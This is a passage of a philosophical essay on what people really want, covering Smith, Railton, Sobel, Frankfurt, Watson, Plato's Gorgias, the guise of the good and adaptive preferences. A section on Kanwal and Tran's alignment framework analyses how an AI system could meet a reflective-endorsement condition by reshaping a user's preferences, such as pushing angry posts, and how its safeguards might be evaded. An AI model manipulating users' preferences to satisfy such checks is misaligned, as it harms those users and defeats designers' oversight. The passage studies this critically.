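Smith's view is attractive mainly because it explains why moral judgements motivate people. These judgements look like beliefs, and according to a tradition that goes back to Hume, beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. Yet if the reader becomes convinced that it would be right to attend tonight's council meeting, we expect her to feel some inclination to go. On Smith's account, she has come to believe that she would want herself to go if she were fully rational. If she believes that and feels no inclination to go, she is failing by her own standards. So anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Exhaustion and depression are common examples of such irrationality.

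The amoralist is a counterexample to this claim. He judges an act right but has no desire to do it, and he doesn't seem exhausted, depressed or confused. Smith, following R. M. Hare, replies that the amoralist isn't really making a moral judgement. When he calls the act "right", he means something like "what other people call right". Smith compares him to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably but arguably still lacks our concept of colour.

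Railton's knave, who admits he is unjust and doesn't care, is difficult to describe in this way. His schemes depend on telling people who are just from people who only have a reputation for it. Someone who used "just" to mean "what others call just" could not think that everyone else had misjudged a man. Smith could answer that a blind person with a good instrument can also correct sighted people about colours. That is true, but it shows only that using a word skilfully doesn't settle whether someone has the concept, so the knave may or may not have the concept of justice.

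Smith also argues from what happens when people change their minds. If a friend persuades the reader that she was wrong and ought to be at her daughter's concert instead, she will become motivated to go, at least if she is a good person. Those who think a moral judgement can fail to motivate a rational person need another explanation for this change, and the obvious one is that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith finds this unattractive because good people care directly about their daughters, their friends and honesty. In his view, someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have made a fetish of morality.

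The caricature seems unfair, since a person can love her daughter and also want to do the right thing, and the second desire helps when she isn't sure what the right thing is. The externalist explanation therefore remains viable, and a rational amoralist remains possible.

Even if Smith is completely right, his account shows only that the amoralist is irrational not to want to do what he judges right, not that he secretly wants to do it. An observer who says "you agree that it's right, so deep down you want it" has confused what a rational person would want with what this man wants.

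### One mind and many lives

All these accounts suppose that an informed self can compare the options. That is easy enough with milk and broth. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable for whole lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer gwern, reconstructs his argument as a process of elimination:

1. The adviser might judge a life without living it. But some facts about what a life is like can be learned only by living it, so she would be missing information.
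2. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then each life changes how she experiences the next. Sobel's example is a first kiss, because someone who has already had many cannot find out what it is like never to have kissed anyone before.
3. She might forget each life before she starts another. Then she experiences each one freshly, but she may judge them differently from inside each, and something has to decide which verdict counts.

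Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the ideal behind the procedure, which she calls a "birds-eye point of view". The adviser would have to take in the points of view of the person she would become in a religious life and of the people she would become in various secular ones. These people differ in character as well as in knowledge. The nun may find the barrister's life empty, and the barrister may think the nun is wasting hers. An adviser who fully appreciates both lives will have her own character, which may be very unlike that of the woman who asked for advice. Rosati therefore doubts that the woman has to accept the adviser as an authority. Sobel adds that a being with such powers might find our lives so pathetic that it would wish us dead.

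The forum post collects several replies. Anton Tupa argues that the adviser can judge a life accurately without taking up its point of view, because knowing what something is like isn't evaluative in any important sense. This is hard to accept about pineapple, because judging it depends almost entirely on knowing what it tastes like. Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate several viewpoints. Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives in pairs. He asks for a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, and people can't compare ice creams any more precisely than that.

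Gwern replies that Sobel's argument needs the adviser never to be wrong, and that no moral theory could meet this standard. Someone who believes in duties may also face a case in which nobody can work out what duty requires. One commenter on the post makes a related point with two people who live for a single day. Alice spends it with a good book, while angry baboons spend it beating up Bob. The commenter's point is that we can tell Alice has the better day without a bird's-eye view.

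So if the objection is right, we can still compare lives, but we can't assume that every pair has a ranking. Another commenter suggests treating two lives as incomparable if some equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. The two lives may be incomparable in this sense for someone choosing between a convent and the bar.

Railton's account still depends on the adviser whose authority Rosati questioned, though he might hope to avoid the problem by relying on the reduction basis instead. He says that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs would remove any essential reference to *A+*. But he identifies the reduction basis as the facts that *A+* would use in reaching a view, so until somebody has the theory, we need the adviser to tell us which facts about the woman count.

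Railton suggests a way of reaching the fully informed self by small steps. We have a fair idea of how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned about the milk, and a large change in belief might be a long series of such lessons. This works only if the order of the lessons makes no difference. Railton calls that a big "if", and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since argued that idealised selves may diverge. If Lonnie-Plus found several sets of wants equally good, Railton would accept them all as best for Lonnie, so he is less committed to a single answer than the phrase "really wants" implies.

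### Which facts, and how to present them

Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation of the facts, and Velleman objects that the facts don't determine which representation that is. The same fact can be put in words, numbers or images, and each may move a person differently. Suppose the reader spends an hour a night on angry posts. She can think of this as an hour, as 365 hours a year, or as nine working weeks, or she can picture one particular evening when her daughter gave up waiting and went to bed. All of these can be accurate, but she might shrug at the first and delete the app after the last.

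The disease experiment produced a similar effect even though participants had all the numbers, so more information would not obviously have helped.

A defender could require the informed self to consider every accurate presentation. But the order in which she considers them and the time she spends on each may also affect what she ends up wanting. Alternatively, the defender could say that a person really wants something only if she would want it under all reasonable presentations. This rule is sensible, and Lonnie's clear fluids would probably pass. But it leaves many wants undecided, and the facts alone don't determine which presentations are reasonable, for example whether the picture of the daughter on the stairs informs the reader or manipulates her.

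Loeb objects to the amount of information that Brandt and Railton each allow. Brandt limits the patient to the science of her day, and Loeb thinks this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. If Lonnie had fallen ill before anyone understood dehydration, he could not have learned through cognitive psychotherapy that milk was bad for him, but it would still have harmed him. Railton avoids this problem by giving *A+* complete information. But a person might need several lifetimes to learn it all, and her judgement of what is good may keep changing as she learns.

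The usual answer is that the fully informed self is an ideal, so human limits don't apply to it. Loeb replies that such a self would violate the laws of psychology. Gwern isn't persuaded, because the laws of physics permit many kinds of mind besides human ones. This shows that such a mind could exist, but not that it would still be Lonnie's. If Lonnie is supposed to trust Lonnie-Plus, there must be some reason to think of Lonnie-Plus as Lonnie.

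### Why idealise at all?

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, takes these difficulties as a reason to drop the requirement of full information and return to actual desires. He points out that Sobel and Rosati attack full information in particular, so even if they succeed, they don't refute other desire theories, such as one that requires less information. Murphy prefers to require none, because he finds no principled basis for moving from the desires people have to the desires they would have if they knew more.

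This puts him in the same position as Heathwood, with the same difficulty over things a person has never heard of. Donald Hubin, who also counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake, suggests a solution. If someone gets what she asked for and is disappointed, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Someone who has never heard of pineapple but would love it may already want pleasant tastes in general. Sobel grants that this makes actual desires a much more plausible standard, and perhaps as accurate as informed ones.

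David Enoch's question is more damaging, because it applies even if an informed self would always give the right answer. He asks why anyone who believes that desires *make* things good should want to improve the desires first. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check her watch's battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a new battery would have nothing to correct. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear what her ignorance could lead her to get wrong. If improving her desires brings them closer to what is good for her, then apparently something other than her desires determines what is good for her.

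Enoch considers several reasons to idealise. Idealising may give more plausible verdicts, but anyone can design a theory to fit the verdicts they already accept. People who are unsure what they want also try to imagine the options more fully, but Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are facts about value to discover. He concedes that philosophers who admit they are revising our ordinary idea of value don't have to explain that assumption in its own terms.

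Sobel called full-information accounts unworkable in 1994 but defends them here. On his view, the informed self does have an independent fact to get right, which is what the option is like. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage she has imagined, and the actual marriage would be different. Sobel thinks a desire that would survive an accurate picture of its object is more truly *for* that object, and that people ordinarily mean such desires when they talk about what they "really want".

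He illustrates this with a test to find out which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and change the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win, so the test isn't rigged. Enoch also suggests that only a person's actual desires can connect her good to her without alienating her from it. Sobel finds this strange, because travellers happily ask locals where to eat and don't feel that the answer threatens who they are.

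Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's answer does explain why a person who cares about her own desires would want accurate information about their objects. It gives weaker support to the other improvements that idealisers often add. The reader could have an accurate picture of an evening of angry posts and still want it when she is tired. If we say that only her rested self counts, we are doing more than telling her what the evening would be like. The ice-cream test has the same feature, since someone who only ever eats ice cream after a curry might reasonably care more about how it tastes then than on a clean palate.

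### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of account to humanity as a whole, to decide what goal to give an AI much more capable than people. He proposed that the AI should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

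Gwern's post suggests that objections to Brandt and Railton may also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, and they largely do. Someone has to decide how to present the facts to billions of people, and in what order. Wishing to be a certain sort of person also adds something that information doesn't provide. A commenter on the post, however, points out that Railton's account defines a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal can use the extrapolated people to find out which ethical theory to follow. That use makes Enoch's objection easy to answer, because improving the watch makes sense if there is a correct time for it to show. But the proposal then relies on an independent answer that humanity's wishes might miss. And if those wishes don't agree about much, the AI will have little to act on, however well it extrapolates them.

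### What this leaves for moral epistemology

On this view, moral epistemology can ground claims about real wants in only one of the three ways proposed, by supplying evidence. If the reader makes a considered judgement when she is calm and knows what the evening would be like, that judgement is reasonable but fallible evidence of what her informed self would want. Its value as evidence comes mostly from her knowledge of the facts, and much less from anything specifically moral.

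The bolder claim is that the reader's real wants just are whatever wants good moral reasoning would leave her with. It fails because Brandt and Railton don't use moral reasoning to define real wants, and Smith, who could, needs fully rational people to converge on the same desires, which nobody has demonstrated they would. Even if they did, that would show what the reader has reason to want, and she might still not want it.

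These accounts have little bearing on the remaining claim, that nobody can infer what people want from their behaviour without making a value judgement, because they assume we can already identify the desires they start from. Velleman's objection gives the claim some support, though, because even a person with all the facts needs a view about which way of presenting them is fair.

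## The view that a person's own endorsement decides

Better information doesn't always show which of a person's desires is really hers. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, imagines suddenly feeling a desire to kill the son he loves. He hasn't misunderstood anything about his son, and the desire is real, but it horrifies him and he does all he can to keep from acting on it. He concludes that he doesn't really want to kill his son and doesn't have even a weak reason to do it.

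On this view, a desire gives a person a reason to act only if she accepts it as her own, which gives it some place among her priorities. If she disowns it, it has no place among them. Brandt and Railton would ask what she would want if she knew more, whereas Frankfurt asks which of her existing attitudes she identifies with.

### Addicts who behave alike

Harry Frankfurt first worked out the idea in 1971 by comparing addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and, though he wants the drug, also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on the desire to stay off it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. An observer who recorded only what each man took could not tell them apart. But on Frankfurt's account, the willing addict has made the craving his own, while the unwilling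 addict takes the drug against his will.

The two men differ in their second-order desires. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to *have* a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act, and he calls the second kind of wanting a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug at all. Only a volition shows which desire a person has sided with. Frankfurt also describes an addict with no second-order volitions, whom he calls a wanton. This addict may feel torn and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

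Late at night the news reader wants to open another angry post and also wants to go to sleep. If she wants the desire for sleep to win but opens the post anyway, by Frankfurt's test she acts against her will. She needn't think the post is morally bad, because Frankfurt allows people to form volitions on any basis, even a whim. Real habits may be less clear-cut. Greenspan, a philosopher who used to smoke, recalls hardly any conflict about being a smoker as such.

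### Why the higher desire should count for more

A second-order volition is just another desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why anyone should care more about it than about the desires it concerns, since it may only add another competing desire to the conflict. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to back it, the third will need a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question arises. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to continue to higher orders. If it means more, then what matters is commitment, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without forming any desire about their desires.

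Watson seems right about the 1971 version. Frankfurt's later answer is wholeheartedness, which a person has when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and nothing in her, at any level, opposes it. In "The Faintest Passion" he explains that being satisfied with a desire means having no inclination to change it. This isn't a further attitude towards the desire, so there is nothing more for her to endorse.

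This stops the regress, but a person may also have no inclination to change because she is worn out. Frankfurt allows that people sometimes accept their desires "in weary resignation". A reader who gives up after fighting her habit for years might then count as really wanting the posts, which would probably surprise her. Frankfurt does require that the satisfaction come from some understanding of her own state, which excludes someone who is numb but perhaps not someone who has given up.

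### Valuing something and wanting it

Watson himself proposes that a person's values are the attitudes that represent her own view. To value something is to judge it good or worthwhile, and people can want things they don't value at all. His example is a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child. She places no value on drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

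Lasting desires can be like this too. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One values sex but thinks a celibate life will fulfil him more, so he believes he is giving up something good. The other has sexual desires but does not value sex. He believes these desires are the devil's work and that he loses nothing by refusing them.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would say make a life good and defensible, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Together with her factual beliefs, these values lead to judgements about what to do, all things considered. She is free to the extent that these judgements determine what she does. Like Railton, Watson thinks a value must sometimes move the person who claims to hold it.

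Endorsement has authority partly because it follows from a judgement about what is worth doing. Someone deciding how to spend an evening usually starts by asking what would be worth doing, rather than by inspecting her desires. She may think of something she had no desire to do until then, such as phoning her sister. Once she has decided to phone, she naturally forms a second-order volition, wanting her desire to phone to win out over her other desires.

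Watson can also explain why some sincere statements mislead. A desire may temporarily change a person's judgement. At midnight, the reader may say it is important to follow the latest outrage, though she thinks otherwise before and after. Other attitudes sound like values but are only habits. Someone raised to think divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson classes her aversion with the appetites.

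He later conceded that a person can fully endorse something she doesn't think is best. She might think practising the piano is a better use of Sunday afternoon and still spend it on a silly quiz, without regret or inner conflict. It would be priggish to insist that she didn't really want to do the quiz.

### Standing policies

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies intention and planning, explains endorsement by a person's policies instead. A policy is an intention that covers many occasions, such as the intention to always wear a seat belt. Some policies concern a person's own desires. When the reader decides how to spend an evening, she might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish to see what the other side has just said.

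Bratman argues that such policies represent where she stands because they connect her thoughts and actions over time. She forms the policy in March, acts on it in June and expects to keep to it, and on one influential account of personal identity, such links help make her the same person throughout. He adds that the policy mustn't clash with her other policies about which desires to heed. Bratman can also answer Watson's worry about extra contenders. The reader can want both to stay up and to sleep, but she can't sensibly intend to do both, so forming an intention settles the conflict in a way that acquiring another desire would not.

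Bratman adds a reason to treat the reader's verdict after her week of thought as more than a mood, provided she turns it into a policy and keeps to it. An observer can check over several months whether she does. But people outgrow their policies. A woman who resolved at twenty never to depend on anyone may still live by that rule at fifty, even though her occasional wish to ask for help is by then closer to what she cares about.

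### Huckleberry Finn

Huckleberry Finn is a problem for all three accounts. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim to escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim, and then despises himself for being weak. His values and his resolution both favour handing Jim over, and he wishes he had the will to do it. So each account seems to imply that Huck really wants to hand Jim over, and that his loyalty to Jim defeats him much as the craving defeats the unwilling addict.

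The philosopher Nomy Arpaly reads the story differently. She thinks Huck deserves credit for not betraying Jim. In her reading, he can't do it because days of talking with Jim on the raft have led him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he would never put it that way. He therefore acts for a good reason without recognising it as one. She and Timothy Schroeder propose that an act expresses who someone is to the extent that the desires behind it are deep and fit with the rest of what the person cares about and believes, whether or not the person approves of those desires.

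Frankfurt's work suggests a reply. He describes people who think an action is appropriate or even required, but find they can't go through with it because of what they care about. Love, in his sense, is a concern for someone's good that a person can't start or stop at will. If Huck loves Jim, protecting him is one of Huck's own ends. This reply gives a more attractive verdict, but it is no longer quite an endorsement view, because it makes Huck's real want depend on something he can't help caring about and explicitly disowns.

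Some of the appeal of Arpaly's reading may also come from our own opinion of slavery. Imagine another boy who believes that slavery is wrong and has promised to help Jim, but finds that a contempt he picked up in childhood stops him. Few people would say that this boy really wants Jim caught, even if his contempt is as deep as Huck's friendship. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that people tend to count a desire as part of someone's true self when they themselves think the desire is good. This tendency may also affect what people say about Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who condemned his own attraction to men.

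### Where the endorsement came from

Huck got his conscience from a society that kept slaves. Watson could say that Huck has merely absorbed an aversion, like the woman who recoils from divorce. But Huck also judges, when calm, that helping Jim is wrong. Upbringing can shape a person's values as well as her desires, so appealing to her values doesn't remove the influence of her upbringing.

Frankfurt accepts this. In his view, a desire is a person's own because she identifies with it now, whatever caused her to do so. He points out that nobody designs their life from scratch, and sees no reason why causes outside a person's control couldn't leave her with a will free of conflict. In 1971 he took the same view of deliberate manipulation. Even if somebody deliberately addicted the willing addict, both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

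Other philosophers consider how a desire arose. John Christman asks, roughly, whether a person would reject a desire if she knew how she had come to have it. This test works in crude cases, such as when she discovers that a firm has been making her angry to sell advertising. A more thorough manipulator would also get her to approve of the method. Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options, raise a similar difficulty, because people may later defend the adjustment.

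Frankfurt's answer seems acceptable if we only want to know what the reader wants now. If the firm has made her love angry posts, she does love them. But the firm can't cite her approval to justify what it did, because it could have made her approve of many other things in the same way.

### Approval at the end of the process

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn reflective endorsement into a formal condition on AI systems. They argue that people's preferences change as they interact with a system, so they assess a whole course of interaction instead of single choices. They write $\tau$ for this course. It records, at each step from 0 to $T$, the state of the world, the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and her beliefs, what the system did, and how it presented information and options to her. A policy here is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and it is admissible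 only if

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course when she judges it by $\theta_T$, the preferences she has at the end. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative. $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. She therefore has to look back from the end and more or less endorse how things went.

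This handles ordinary regret well. A language course that bores the reader every evening can pass if she is glad of it afterwards, and a binge that she enjoys and then regrets can fail. But the system also helps to produce the preferences by which she judges it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tolerance is 0.2 and an app could run her year in either of two ways:

| The app's year | What happens to her preferences | Dissatisfaction by her final preferences | Dissatisfaction by her original preferences |
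|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of posts | They stay the same, and she resents some lost evenings | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mostly angry posts | She comes to think that anyone who ignores politics is a coward | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Only the year of angry posts meets the condition. The app can meet it by giving her a better year or by changing the person who will judge that year, and the condition doesn't distinguish between the two.

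Kanwal and Tran add safeguards to the condition. The most direct one limits influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. The gap may not exceed a fixed cap at any step, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a total budget. If the baseline were an app that left the reader's preferences alone, a tight cap would rule out the year of angry posts. But the measure compares averages, so an app equally likely to make her a zealot for either side might show no gap. The measure also treats a change for the better like a change for the worse. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it might be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction.

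They also require that the system not be expected to make the beliefs that shape her preferences less factually accurate. This would stop the app from lying to her. The rule does not cover moral disagreement, so the app could still show her a stream of true and infuriating stories, provided the stories left her no more mistaken about the facts. Another constraint limits conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values, but the app could reduce that conflict by wearing down her commitment to quiet evenings. Finally, when the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, including her ability to change her mind. That would help early on, but less once the app had made her predictable.

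Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, without experiments. They say that once a model includes preference change, alignment has no definite answer until someone decides which changes count as improvements. That decision can't rest on a person's endorsement if the changes in question produce the endorsement.

### What asking her can settle

Even so, asking the reader which desires she endorses can often bring what she says closer to what she would hold on reflection. Someone could ask her on a calm afternoon which desire she wants to win at eleven at night, and whether she would be relieved or sorry to lose her appetite for angry posts. If she said "in-depth reporting" only because it sounded respectable, she will probably find that she wouldn't miss the desire for it. The local campaigner would want to keep her interest in the angry posts, so by this test they are what she really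 wants.

None of this requires moral knowledge. Frankfurt holds that what a person cares about is a factual matter, and that she has to know it before she can work out what she should care about. Even if she learned what morality demands, she would still have to decide how much that matters to her. He leaves open whether the things she would care about if she were properly acquainted with them also count. Including them would bring back some of the problems of the better-informed self.

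The questions have no answer if the reader is torn, like the Joe whose regrets change with his surroundings. They may also have a clear answer that troubles everyone else. Suppose she embraces the angry posts, the evenings they take up and the person she has become, but her sister thinks the posts have made her cruel. Frankfurt discusses Hume's more extreme example of someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger. He calls such a person's will deformed but denies that it rests on any mistake. The reader is nowhere near that bad, and if she is wholehearted, her sister can't use this view to argue that deep down she wants something else.

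## The view that what is good settles what people really want

The reader's sister could find the argument she needs in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates says that people want what is good for them, so anyone who harms himself by mistake hasn't done what he wanted. If that is right, the reader may really want to be free of the angry posts, even though she chooses them, approves of them and would still approve of them whatever she learned.

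Socrates is arguing with Polus, who admires orators because they can have anyone they like killed, banished or robbed, just as tyrants can. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants do whatever they think best, but practically nothing that they want. Polus finds this monstrous. Socrates defends it roughly as follows:

1. When someone does a thing for the sake of a further end, what he wants is the end. A patient who swallows nasty medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a voyage wants wealth.
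2. Killing, banishing and confiscating are neither good nor bad in themselves, just as walking and sitting are neither.
3. People do such things for the sake of something good. A tyrant has a man killed because he thinks he will be better off for it.
4. People want what is good, so the tyrant wants the killing if it benefits him and doesn't want it if it harms him.
5. Suppose that the killing harms him, although he thinks it benefits him.
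6. Then he has done what he thought best, but he hasn't done what he wanted.

"Good" here means good for the person who acts, so Socrates isn't yet appealing to morality.

The fourth step is the disputed one. Polus has agreed that the tyrant acts for the sake of something he *thinks* is good, and Socrates concludes that the tyrant wants the killing only if it *is* good. A similar question arises for a driver who wants to take the quickest way home. She thinks that is the motorway, but there has been an accident and the coast road is now quicker. In one sense she doesn't want to be on the motorway, because she would leave it if she knew. But she feels no inclination to turn off, and if her passenger grabbed the wheel to take the coast road, she could fairly complain that she didn't want to go that way. She wants to take the quickest road, whichever it is, but it doesn't follow that she wants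 to take the coast road.

So Socrates has some support for denying that the tyrant wanted the killing. Heathwood could say much the same, since the killing was only a means to something else and failed to achieve it. But the sister also needs to say what the reader *does* want, and the driver's case suggests that she can't learn this just by finding out what would be good for the reader.

Socrates' opening claim about means is also too strong. Most patients do want to take their medicine, because they want to get well. He seems to allow for this by the fourth step, where he says that people want to do such things if they are beneficial.

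Polus later brings up Archelaus, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother to become ruler of Macedonia. Polus thinks Archelaus is happy. The six steps don't show otherwise, because they don't establish what is good for Archelaus. Socrates has to add that doing wrong is the greatest evil for the wrongdoer before he can conclude that Archelaus hasn't done what he wanted. Moral epistemology would then have a very large role, since nobody could know what Archelaus wanted without knowing whether injustice harms the unjust.

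### The guise of the good

Modern philosophers have tried to connect wanting and goodness more closely. Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* surveys the thesis that whenever people act intentionally, they take what they are doing to be good. Many defenders of this thesis also hold that whenever people desire something, they take it to be good.

The thesis is attractive mainly because it explains why some wants make sense and others don't. Suppose a man says he is pumping water so that it will run a mile further south. We would still want to know why he wants that. If he says that children there have no clean water, we have no more questions. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who collects every green book in his house and spreads them on the roof for no particular reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio he comes across, without wanting to hear anything. We could learn to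 predict what these two will do next, but it would be odd to say we understood what they wanted.

One of Velleman's objections in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) is that small children want things long before they have the idea of something being worth wanting. Adults seem to teach them this idea by disciplining the wants they already have. Defenders can reply that seeing something as good doesn't require a thought with the word "good" in it. A child who believes that it is raining takes this to be true without needing to think that the sentence "it is raining" is true. Similarly, a child who wants a biscuit might take having it to be good just by wanting it.

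Velleman thinks this reply proves too little. Someone who daydreams about being rich also represents it as true that she is rich, but a daydream isn't a judgement about anything. A belief is a judgement because the believer adjusts it to the evidence and so aims at the truth. Velleman sees no sign that desire aims at the good in this way. He suggests that it aims only at what is attainable, because a person can *wish* for something she knows is impossible but can't desire it.

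Velleman's other objection is that people sometimes want things because they are bad. Satan in *Paradise Lost* declares "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought Satan could make sense of this by pointing to the freedom of an unsubmissive will. Velleman complains that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves something good. Velleman also describes a man in despair who smashes crockery because it is a worthless thing to do. If doing so struck the man as good for someone in his condition, he would pointedly avoid it.

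Tenenbaum points out that if badness as such attracted Satan, he should also be drawn to foul-tasting food, badly played music and boring activities, but he doesn't seem to be. Tenenbaum also compares some desires to visual illusions. Two lines can look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal, and in the same way, hitting an opponent can look good to an angry squash player who knows there is nothing good about it.

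The comparison with illusions explains temptation fairly well. It works less well for the man in despair, because if something looked good to him, that would put him off. A defender could say that smashing things still strikes the man as fitting. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, notes that "good" in this debate covers anything that seems to justify an action, and need not mean valuable. With so broad a meaning, the thesis survives but tells us very little about which things people want.

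Kieran Setiya objects that people can act intentionally without any favourable view of what they are doing. Even if acting intentionally requires knowing your own reason for acting, that reason is just the one that explains the action, and bad reasons explain actions as well as good ones do. So it seems possible to know that your reason is a bad one and act on it anyway. Tenenbaum thinks Setiya may be confusing an onlooker's point of view with the agent's. An onlooker can see that I believe something on poor evidence, but it is far from clear that I can believe it while regarding my evidence as inadequate. It may be just as hard to act on a reason that I consider no reason at all.

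Setiya also doubts that seeing something as good makes it intelligible. If a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles, we are baffled, and it doesn't help to hear that she considers this a good reason. Boswell discusses a man called Dave, who knelt in front of an oncoming car because it seemed to be what he should do. The driver stopped in time, and some 25 years later Dave still couldn't explain what he had done. Boswell answers that an action makes sense to someone only if she sees a *specific* kind of good in it. We would understand the coffee drinker if she thought she was honouring a great writer, even if we wondered where she got that idea.

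This is a good answer to Setiya, and the thesis may well be true of most of what people do. But it wouldn't give the sister what she needs. The thesis's defenders compare wanting with believing, and someone who believes something false still believes it. If the reader thinks the chemist's is open when it has shut, nobody would say that deep down she believes it is shut. By the same comparison, if she wants something bad because it looks good to her, she is mistaken, but she still wants it.

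### Charity towards other minds

Another modern argument starts from how we find out what anyone wants. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson considers how someone could interpret speakers whose language she doesn't understand. She can't start with a detailed list of their beliefs, because she would need to understand their language to make one, so she has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. Davidson's solution relies on charity, which means interpreting people as largely right by the interpreter's own standards. In later work he extended this from beliefs to values.

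In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including which events in his history depended on which others, and having to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. One constraint Lewis proposes is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make rational sense of his behaviour. Another is a principle of charity, on which Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place. The principle allows Karl to like different things from us. Lewis assumes that we share with him a way of learning from evidence and some basic values, and that a different life would have led us to different conclusions.

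The man at the pump shows why an interpreter might need charity about desires as well as beliefs. He moves his arms in the same way whether he wants the children to have clean water or only wants the water to be a mile further south. More observation might help, for example if he stopped when the children moved away, but observation alone can't rule out every alternative, as a later section explains. Lewis later gave a stranger example, in which someone who looks after his health might want a long life, or might want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If he was born on a Tuesday, the two desires will produce the same behaviour. Lewis thought that interpreting people correctly includes crediting them with the first kind of desire.

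To apply the principle of charity, an interpreter has to judge which desires are sensible, and so what is worth wanting. Davidson and Lewis held that part of having a desire is that the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of you includes it. If they are right, charity is more than a useful shortcut that better instruments might one day replace. Someone with no idea of what is worth wanting could not find out what people want, just as someone with no grasp of logic could not find out what they believe.

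An interpreter may need only modest knowledge of what is good. Anyone who can see the point of clean water can interpret the man at the pump, whatever she thinks about justice or the moral law. Lewis's constraint also refers to what *we* would want in Karl's place, and an interpreter with odd values might apply it sincerely and get odd results. If charity requires only that Karl and his interpreter agree, the interpreter needs to know her own values, but they need not be correct. Moral epistemology becomes relevant only if some values are better founded than others and an interpreter who holds the better ones understands people better. It is natural to think this about an interpreter who sees no point in clean water, but much harder to show it about two interpreters who disagree over how to spend an evening.

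Charity also gives Socrates only limited support, because it requires that people's desires be *largely* sensible, which leaves room for bad ones. An interpreter can make good sense of Archelaus by supposing that he wanted power, safety and a throne, and that he really did want to kill his relatives because they stood in the way. Redescribing him as wanting to serve his uncle loyally would be less charitable, since it would make most of what he did incomprehensible.

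Some philosophers reject charity even as a claim about beliefs. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, couldn't even arise, which he thinks is absurd. A similar worry applies to wants. We seem able to imagine a community in which most people want things that are bad for them, and a principle that ruled this out in advance would look more like optimism than a method of interpretation. Lewis can partly meet this worry by allowing for the circumstances that led people into error, but the more he allows for them, the less the principle guarantees that what people want is good.

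### People who have learned to want little

Archelaus wanted too much, but the view that what is good settles what people really want is more appealing when people seem to want too little because their circumstances have taught them not to expect more.

The political theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, a preference is adaptive if a lack of options has shaped it without the person noticing. He finds it much less troubling when people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options change. If the fox would start to like grapes once he could reach them, his dislike probably came more from being unable to reach them than from their taste.

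Elster asks how a person came by a preference, which is a separate question from whether the preference is bad for her. Someone who fails to get into music school may gradually care less about music and more about gardening, without ever deciding to. Elster's question makes her love of gardening suspect because of how it formed, though she would probably be surprised to hear this.

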